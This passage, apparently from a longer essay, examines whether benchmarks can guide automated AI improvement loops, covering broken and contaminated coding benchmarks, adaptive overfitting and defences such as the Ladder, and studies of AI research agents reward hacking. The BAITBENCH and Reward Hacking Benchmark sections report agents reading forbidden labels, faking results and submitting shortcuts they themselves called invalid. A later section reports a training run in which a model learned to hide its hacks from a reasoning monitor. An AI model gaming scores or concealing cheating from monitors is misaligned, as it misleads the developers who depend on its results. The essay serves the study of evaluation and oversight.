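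OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The top pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one.

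Some of those passes may reflect tests that were too weak. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes through as the most common fault, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Overly strict tests hold a loop back, but weak ones can steer it toward incomplete fixes. A partial fix that passes scores the same as a complete one, so if partial fixes take less time or fewer tokens, the loop can do more of them within its budget, and more search makes this problem worse.

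### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its issues and fixes have been public for years in code that AI companies train on. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

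OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task, adapting its prompts to their answers. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's description and the corrected code, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, another model checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away.

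How contamination affects a loop depends on what the loop can change. If every candidate uses the same model and recalls the same fixes, contamination raises all their scores equally, and the tasks solved from memory stop distinguishing between candidates. The effect can be worse if the loop edits prompts. OpenAI's probe searched automatically for prompts that bring out memorised fixes, and a loop could find similar prompts without anyone intending it. An instruction to recall how later versions of a project solved the problem would raise the score but would not help with a bug that nobody has fixed. A loop that chooses training data could favour old release notes and bug discussions for the same reason. In these cases, more search can keep raising the score without improving the ability to fix new bugs.

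### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even a benchmark with accurate tests and fresh tasks may leave out qualities people care about. METR asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches were written by AI. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

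To measure how strict and consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

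Some patches had poor code quality because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or failed to fix the issue despite passing the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches with faults in their basic function. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

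METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual checks, which may have affected their judgement. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests, and a small check found an exception in only one of 27 issues. OpenAI found many more tests that were too strict, but it had looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing.

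Whether the gap was growing is much less certain. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level and mostly disappears without GPT-5. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that a flat line fits the merge rates better than a rising one and concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models from a single study cannot support such a broad conclusion, and METR's newer data on developers' speed suggests that models did improve.

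A loop that optimises only for passing tests will not protect maintainability. At first this may not matter, because a more capable model tends to write more correct and cleaner code. Later, when the easy gains are gone, the loop may keep changes that pass another test by adding a special case or a duplicate function. The harm could build up in a loop that edits its own agent's code, since each new version builds on the code of earlier ones.

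### Benchmarks for mergeable code

One remedy is to score the missing qualities. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark of 150 tasks that tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, report that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet to score any points. The remaining points depend on qualities such as style and readability.

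The grading combines several methods. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model can adapt them if a valid patch uses different names. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. Other rules limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may change, and a language model grades code quality. To find loopholes, task writers tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. On one task, its warning messages looked exactly right to a user, but it sent some of them through a different part of the program. A maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the warning function would not have affected those messages.

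Optimising this score would push a loop towards cleaner code, though the loop could also exploit the language model's judgements, which are a new weakness. If strict scoring gives most candidates zero on most tasks, each run provides little information and the loop needs more runs to tell two candidates apart. Adding tasks would help, but each takes a maintainer a working week. The benchmark has also needed repairs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this revision gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

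Merging is an imperfect measure of good code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,214 proposed changes and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged a change. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written clean-up changes, although many introduced new warnings from code-checking tools. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eight made it slower for at least one size of input, and 14 changed its behaviour in ways that the description did not mention. A loop that used merging as its score could learn to write changes that look good to a busy reviewer.

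### Whether an invalid test can still rank systems

A loop only compares candidates, so the score doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If a candidate's score S depends on its true value V as S = a + bV, with b greater than zero, the candidate with the highest score also has the highest true value, however much the score overstates it. Rankings of independently built systems have also stayed stable through years of reuse of the same tests. A defender of SWE-bench Verified could accept METR's result in full and still use the benchmark for selection.

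METR's data partly supports this defence. The table gives each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
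| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model comes first in both columns, and six of the ten pairs of models keep their order. Three pairs reverse, and GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length, so some of the reversals may be noise, but GPT-5's fall fits the maintainers' complaints about its code.

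Different benchmarks rank models similarly partly because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size. The agreement that comes from size is not evidence that the rankings are sound when a loop compares versions of one model.

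Kearns then tried to estimate the abilities behind the scores. His model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test, and lets the abilities depend on model size. A standard analysis had produced one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His model produced three main abilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, and he argues that the single general ability mostly reflected model size. But an intermediate version that replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves and left size out gave almost the same split, so the curves may account for most of the change. When he used the estimated abilities to predict the best models' scores on a task set he had held back, the average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading rival method. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from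 a single task set.

All this evidence compares models that different teams built for general use. The candidates in a loop are much more similar to each other, and the loop has selected them by their benchmark scores. A flaw that lowers every candidate's score equally, such as a test that none can pass, doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes when some candidates can gain more from a flaw than others, by recalling a fix or writing a partial one that passes, and the loop keeps those candidates. Maintainers could check this directly by reviewing the early and late winners of a single loop to see whether the later ones are really better.

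## What happens when one test is used thousands of times

Even a test with a correct answer key, representative tasks and careful grading can become less informative the more a loop uses it. Its questions are a sample of those that could measure the same ability, and every candidate does somewhat better or worse on that sample than it would on the rest. A loop that keeps selecting on the same sample gradually accumulates candidates that happen to suit those questions. Researchers call the resulting gap between score and ability adaptive overfitting.

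### Luck among many candidates

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a candidate can answer half of all such questions. Its score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. Now let a loop score 150 candidates that are all equally good. The expected maximum of 150 standard normal draws is about 2.65, so if the candidates' errors are independent, the best one will score about 59%, which is 9 points above its true level. When scores vary between runs, an agent can get some of the same benefit by resubmitting unchanged work and hoping for luck.

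Later candidates must then beat the lucky score. A candidate with a true level of 55% would reach 59% only about one time in nine, so the loop would probably discard a real five-point improvement. Retesting the top-scoring candidate on fresh questions would remove the advantage it gained by luck.

All the candidates answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent. An easy sample raises every score without favouring any candidate. Luck can favour one candidate over another only through questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If errors were independent, two candidates at 50% would differ on half the questions. If pairs differ on only 15%, the best of 150 candidates leads by about 5 points instead of 9. If they differ on 5%, it leads by about 3.

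Real models often agree. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models built for ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Candidates in a loop often differ by a single edit, so they may agree even more, but the real differences between them are then small too. If two candidates differ on ten of 200 questions, luck alone typically gives one a lead of about three questions.

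### When earlier scores shape later candidates

If someone fixes all k candidates before seeing any scores, a simple bound limits the damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for a test of n questions:

P(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

The largest error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues calculated that, with 95% probability, ImageNet's 50,000 test images could score 257,397 typical models all to within one point. Going from the 700 experiments in Karpathy's run to 700,000 would raise this kind of error by less than 50%.

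The bound no longer holds once earlier scores influence the choice of later candidates. In the worst case, the error then grows like √(k / n), so the same thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 32.

Blum and Hardt show how an attacker who knows nothing about the subject and sees only scores can climb a leaderboard at this rate with random guesses. The attacker submits k random lists of answers to a yes/no test and keeps the lists that score at least half. For each question, the attacker then submits the answer that most of the kept lists gave. The kept lists agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 150 lists and 200 questions, the vote would score about 69% on the test but would get half of any new questions wrong.

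The table gives expected scores for the same attack on a test of 4,000 questions. The true accuracy is 50% in every case.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

Blum and Hardt ran this attack on simulated data, using 4,000 labels for the public leaderboard and holding back 8,000 others. The final submission had a strongly inflated public score but did no better than chance on the held-back labels.

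An improvement loop does something similar, without anyone intending it, when it adds up many edits that only happen to suit the test.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

One remedy is to let the loop check its candidates on a test without learning much about the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout for this purpose. It needs a training set, which the agent may study freely, and a holdout set, which only the scoring program can read. For each candidate:

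1. The program computes the average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training average. The agent learns only that the sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the candidate has probably overfitted the training set. The program returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
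4. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

Most checks reveal almost nothing about the holdout set, so it can be reused many more times. In theory, the number of candidates that can be checked grows exponentially with the size of the set, provided few of them overfit.

To test the method, Dwork and colleagues created 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip. No program can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. They selected measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. When they reused an ordinary holdout set to check the classifier, its measured accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, and its accuracy estimates were correct to within its threshold of four points. When 20 of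 the measurements did help predict the label, the method still found a good classifier.

However, with the constants in the proof, the guarantee would require about 70 million holdout questions to check 1,000 candidates to within five points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and much looser settings worked in their experiment, but no theorem covers them.

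Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs no training set. It stores the best score so far and compares each new candidate with it. If the candidate beats the record by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the submitter cannot tell how far the candidate fell short. With a margin of two points, the record can rise at most about 50 times, however many candidates arrive, so the replies contain little information about the answer key. For k submissions and a test of n examples, the error in the record grows no faster than (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the submissions are chosen. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method and improved the rate at which the error shrinks with test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

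The Ladder discards small improvements, which may be most of what a mature loop finds. A second version reduces this problem. It compares the candidate with the record holder question by question and requires a lead of one standard error of the difference. For two candidates that differ on 5% of 200 questions, that margin is 1.6 points, so this version would still discard a one-point gain.

When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, this second version of the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scoring. The few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder did little harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

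Many agents working in parallel can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant has several accounts, the number of test questions needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with 100 agents could avoid this by giving them a shared record, because the original guarantee covers any strategy, including one the agents carry out together.

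### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Most researchers used neither remedy. By 2019, they had been tuning models on the same ImageNet images for most of a decade, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new version of the benchmark. The team took photographs of a similar age from the same website and had paid workers select them under nearly the same instructions. They also remade CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images.

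Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The newest models lost the least. If overfitting had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

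Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they instead picked the images that the most workers had matched to the right label, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but that would not change the models' ranking.

Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually splits each test at random into a public part, scored throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples. In the worst case, that many submissions would have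 made the public score nearly meaningless, yet the top tenth of submissions did about one point better on the private part. Where the best submissions to other contests showed overfitting, their private scores were typically less than a point worse than their public scores.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly, another drew all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with about 200 examples or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

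Several things may have protected these communities. Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that researchers could submit only models they had managed to train, a much smaller set than all possible lists of answers. The models were also similar to one another, which Mania and colleagues estimate at least quadrupled the number that ImageNet could reliably score, again assuming that nobody chose them based on earlier scores.

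### Hardt's account of why benchmarks worked

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who helped design both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. He sets out its argument in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although statisticians advised locking them away. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

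Hardt's explanation starts with researchers' use of benchmarks to compare models. Accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but rankings often do. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10's images are tiny. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models.

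Hardt doubts that language models will enjoy the same stability. A worse model may rank higher because its training included more material similar to the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same task data before comparing them. Benchmarks also now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Human graders are also starting to fall behind the models they grade. Other models can act as judges, but when a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-labelled answers would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, summarizes his view that today's tests are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

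### Whether agents get the same protection

Kaggle's contests withstood tens of thousands of submissions, so the conditions of reuse are a greater concern with agents than the number of submissions. Most of these conditions are worse in an improvement loop. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, a twentieth of the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. An agent often sees which tasks failed and why, whereas a Kaggle contestant saw only one score per submission. A pass-or-fail record for 200 questions can reveal up to 200 bits about the test in one round, while the Ladder's usual reply reveals almost none. An agent that logs the scores of its failed edits also loses the accidental protection of checking only whether it has beaten the record.

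Agents can also produce a wider range of candidates. An image classifier had to learn from its training data, but an agent that writes code can add a rule for a single test question, as Codex did with the Quran recordings. The similarity between successive candidates may partly offset this. The history of ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore reassuring about loops in which agents see only total scores on a large test, but it offers little reassurance about loops in which they read every failure on a few hundred tasks.

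*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. In one of its tasks, seven AI agents tried to predict labels that were coin flips, so any lasting score above 50% had to come from fitting the public test. Two AI judges classified an average of 16.3% of the runs as reward hacking. In those runs, median accuracy was 25 points higher on the public test than on a hidden one, compared with half a point higher in the other runs. In most runs, therefore, agents optimised the public score without overfitting it much, even though there was no real pattern to find. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of repeated scoring, because the test file contained the labels and agents often read them, despite instructions to use them only through the scoring program.

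## How AI research agents game the score

An agent is gaming the score, or reward hacking, when it gets its score in a way it could recognise as outside the purpose of the task. It might copy answers from a forbidden file, fake a result that a later step depends on, or change the program that measures success. In BAITBENCH's coin-flip task, for example, agents often read forbidden labels. Gaming differs from the overfitting that builds up when an agent reuses a test in good faith.

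A larger test reduces overfitting but does little against gaming, because a leaked answer key works as well on 10,000 questions as on 200. Instructions, training and monitoring might reduce gaming, since an agent that can recognise a shortcut can also avoid it or report it, but they wouldn't stop scores from rising by luck.

### A shortcut that agents can ignore

Prasad and colleagues built BAITBENCH, released in August 2026, around shortcuts that agents are free to ignore. In each of its three tasks, an agent gets a table of synthetic data with 50 numeric columns and must predict one more value per row. It edits a file of prediction code, runs a fixed scoring program on a public test, logs the result and tries again until its time runs out. The researchers then score the final code on a hidden test without the shortcut.

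In one task the rows come in groups, as if several described the same customer. The value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where β·x is the part that the 50 columns predict and b is an offset specific to the group. The two parts contribute equally to the variation in y. Every group in the public test also appears in the training data, so an agent can estimate b by averaging the group's known values. The hidden test has only new groups, for which the lookup is useless. In the second task, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. The third is the coin-flip task, which has no pattern to find.

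Seven agents attempted 180 runs each, and two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the records. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Five of the seven were above 50%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs contained no logged experiment. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

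The hacking rate was 82.5% in the task with groups, 72.5% in the task with near-copies and 16.3% in the task with coin flips. Across the first two tasks, the typical prediction error of hacked runs was a median of 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. For scale, the best honest predictor in the near-copies task has an error of about 0.8. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the gap shows that their labels were consistent but does not independently confirm them. A loop that kept the hacked runs for their public scores would have recorded gains that disappear on new data.

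### How much of this was gaming

The 57.1% includes some unintentional overfitting, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that happened to fit a misleading score. In the task with groups, the shortcut is sometimes good practice. For example, a shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should use their past spending. The method is wrong only if the predictor has to work for new customers, and the researchers gave no warning about this in half of the runs. In the near-copies task, an agent could try several standard methods and find that copying the nearest row scores best, without noticing the duplicates.

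The other half of the runs give a better measure of gaming, because the researchers told the agents not to rely on leakage, duplicates or overlapping groups, to drop any gain that seemed to come from them, and to report the problem. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points, which may be chance. In a smaller trial, four of the agents also had to label each experiment as valid or invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, 56.3% were still hacked, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

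Both judges agreed that 681 runs were hacked, and Gemini 3 Flash then read what the agents had written in them. In 404 of these runs (59%), the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. It presented the shortcut as a success in 291 of those 404. In the other 113, it described the method as invalid or suspect but submitted it anyway, which makes them the clearest cases of gaming. In another 225 runs, the agent discussed overfitting only in general terms.

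The warning did make agents more likely to call their own methods invalid. In matched pairs where both runs were hacked, they did so in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it. These admissions make hacked runs easier to catch, provided someone reads the agent's notes.

BAITBENCH's tables are small and synthetic, and each contains a trap, so the results do not measure how often agents would meet such traps in real research. The labels also depend on AI judges. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model, from a company with no agent in the study, put the overall rate at 59.5%. But each judge matched human reviewers in only 19 of 25 cases, most of which the researchers had picked because they were difficult.

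Before building BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating. They then told agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results and set targets the agents could not reach, but still saw no clear case of cheating. They credit autoresearch's strict procedure and clear instructions. But BAITBENCH's agents had very similar instructions, including the experiment log and the rule never to stop, and they cheated in more than half of the runs. The better explanation may be that autoresearch scores agents on bits per byte on separate text, which leaves fewer easy shortcuts.

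### Taking the opportunities away

If opportunity matters this much, changing the test environment should work better than warning the agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with 13 models on four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from fragments. Every task had an honest solution. Thaman added no extra weaknesses and followed the common practice of leaving grading scripts and leftover metadata in the agent's working folder. Fixed rules flagged exploits from the log of commands and files.

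On the standard tasks, no runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 were flagged, compared with 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but then learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

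Thaman then tried four simple protections, first one at a time and then together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| A check on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| No access to leftover files | 4.1% |
| A strict grader outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the protections removed 88% of the exploits, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Slightly fewer runs still contained an exploit than the 1.3% or so expected if each protection had blocked its share independently of the others. In one log search task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answer from a leftover index, but it did the search itself once the index was removed.

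The protections may work less well as tasks get harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that offered the same shortcuts but took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average across them doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Both Claude models now had a few flagged runs, though too few to rule out chance for either. Thaman attributes the increase to agents turning to shortcuts when the honest route becomes long by comparison. In an improvement loop, the honest route gets longer over time because the loop finds the easy gains first.

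Thaman also found that when agents had to complete several linked steps, exploits rose sharply at the fifth, the first step that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that agents fake more when they cannot check their own work. Hiding the data stops an agent from copying the answers, but it may also make the agent more likely to invent a result.

Even a low exploit rate matters when a loop keeps the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose that each candidate independently has a 6.5% chance of containing an exploit, and that an exploit always gets the top score. After about ten candidates, the loop has a 50% chance of having kept one. At a rate of 0.8%, reaching that chance takes about 86 candidates, and across 700 experiments, the length of Karpathy's run, at least one exploit is almost certain. This is a pessimistic case because real exploits don't always get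 the top score, but it shows why a rate that seems negligible for one agent doing one job can be too high for a loop.

### Penalising what the monitor can read

Protections block only the exploits that somebody has thought of, so a loop also needs a way to detect the others. One option is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that this can catch far more reward hacking than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor is a weaker model than the one it reads. In Thaman's experiment, among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, in which the model usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed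 the other 28%.

Lowering the score whenever a monitor finds cheating can lead a model to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

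If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would have suggested a large improvement even though the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention its hacks less often, but the comparison does not show that it caused the extra hacking.

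An improvement loop can recreate this problem on purpose. Suppose it keeps the candidate with the highest value of

S − λD

where S is the benchmark score, D is a detector's estimate of how much the candidate cheated, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A candidate can lower D by cheating less or by cheating in ways that the detector misses, and the rule rewards both equally. The detector has become part of the evaluator, and more search will exploit its errors as it exploits the benchmark's.

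How bad this gets depends on what the loop changes. If it trains the agent's own weights, the agent can learn to hide its cheating, as the model in Google's small run apparently did. If it changes only another model's training recipe, the agent's weights stay the same, but the agent can still adapt during the run if it reads in its log which attempts the detector rejected. Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa. A loop could instead use its detector only to stop a run. That gives the agent little information, much as the Ladder does by not reporting small changes in the score. But a fully automated loop then needs a rule for continuing, and if it restarts until the detector flags nothing, it is optimising against the detector again.

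Developers may be able to repair a model's reasoning without training against a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, using no labels or detector. This helped with all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

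### When checking is enough

Gaming doesn't have to stop a loop that has a reliable check, because the loop only has to check the few candidates it would otherwise keep. In Karpathy's run, those were 20 out of 700. Suppose 3% of candidates are real improvements and 0.8% are exploits that look like improvements. The loop then has to check about 1.3 candidates for each real gain. If real improvements later fall to 0.3% as the easy gains run out, and exploits double to 1.6%, it has to check about 6.3. That is easy if a check means one more run on a hidden test, but it is a lot of work if a software maintainer has to read the code.

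An unreliable check is a bigger problem than one that takes a lot of compute. If the check in the later situation catches only 72% of exploits, the loop accepts about three exploits for every two real improvements. Each accepted exploit, like a lucky score, also makes the loop likely to reject real gains of a point or two until someone finds and removes the exploit. At that stage gaming does limit the loop, and more compute would not help much.

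BAITBENCH's hidden test was reliable on the two tasks with real patterns, where every hacked run did worse on it. But the researchers had planted the shortcuts and knew what to remove. If they had split the same table at random, the lookup would have passed because the same customers would have appeared on both sides. To build a better test, they needed to know that the predictor was meant for new customers, and they could not have learned that by monitoring the agent. Gaming therefore mostly makes a loop less efficient if the loop can test its winners on fresh data from the setting where people will use the system. Without such data, gaming can limit the loop's gains.

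## Optimising one benchmark compared with several

When a loop optimises one benchmark, a shortcut that works on that benchmark can raise the score as much as a real improvement. If the loop scores each candidate on several benchmarks that different people built from different material, a shortcut has to work on all of them, which is harder unless the benchmarks share a flaw.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with a loop that optimised performance on a single dataset. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The dataset tested whether the trained model could tell which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels, while two researchers had reached 23% after a week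 of tuning older methods. The team then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. A trial of one idea in Anthropic's production training gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues advised having future loops optimise across several domains and datasets.

Anthropic's next experiment, published in August 2026, did this and also ran the loop on single benchmarks for comparison.

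### The experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures, unwanted behaviours such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. For each failure, they chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the literature, and five others then worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the method was approved, the small model was trained with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics card. A separate program scored the trained model and added the result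 to a shared leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the questions.

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For each one, the program computed the headroom closed, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method removed:

c = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the headroom. The method's overall score was the geometric mean over its k benchmarks:

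(c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k)

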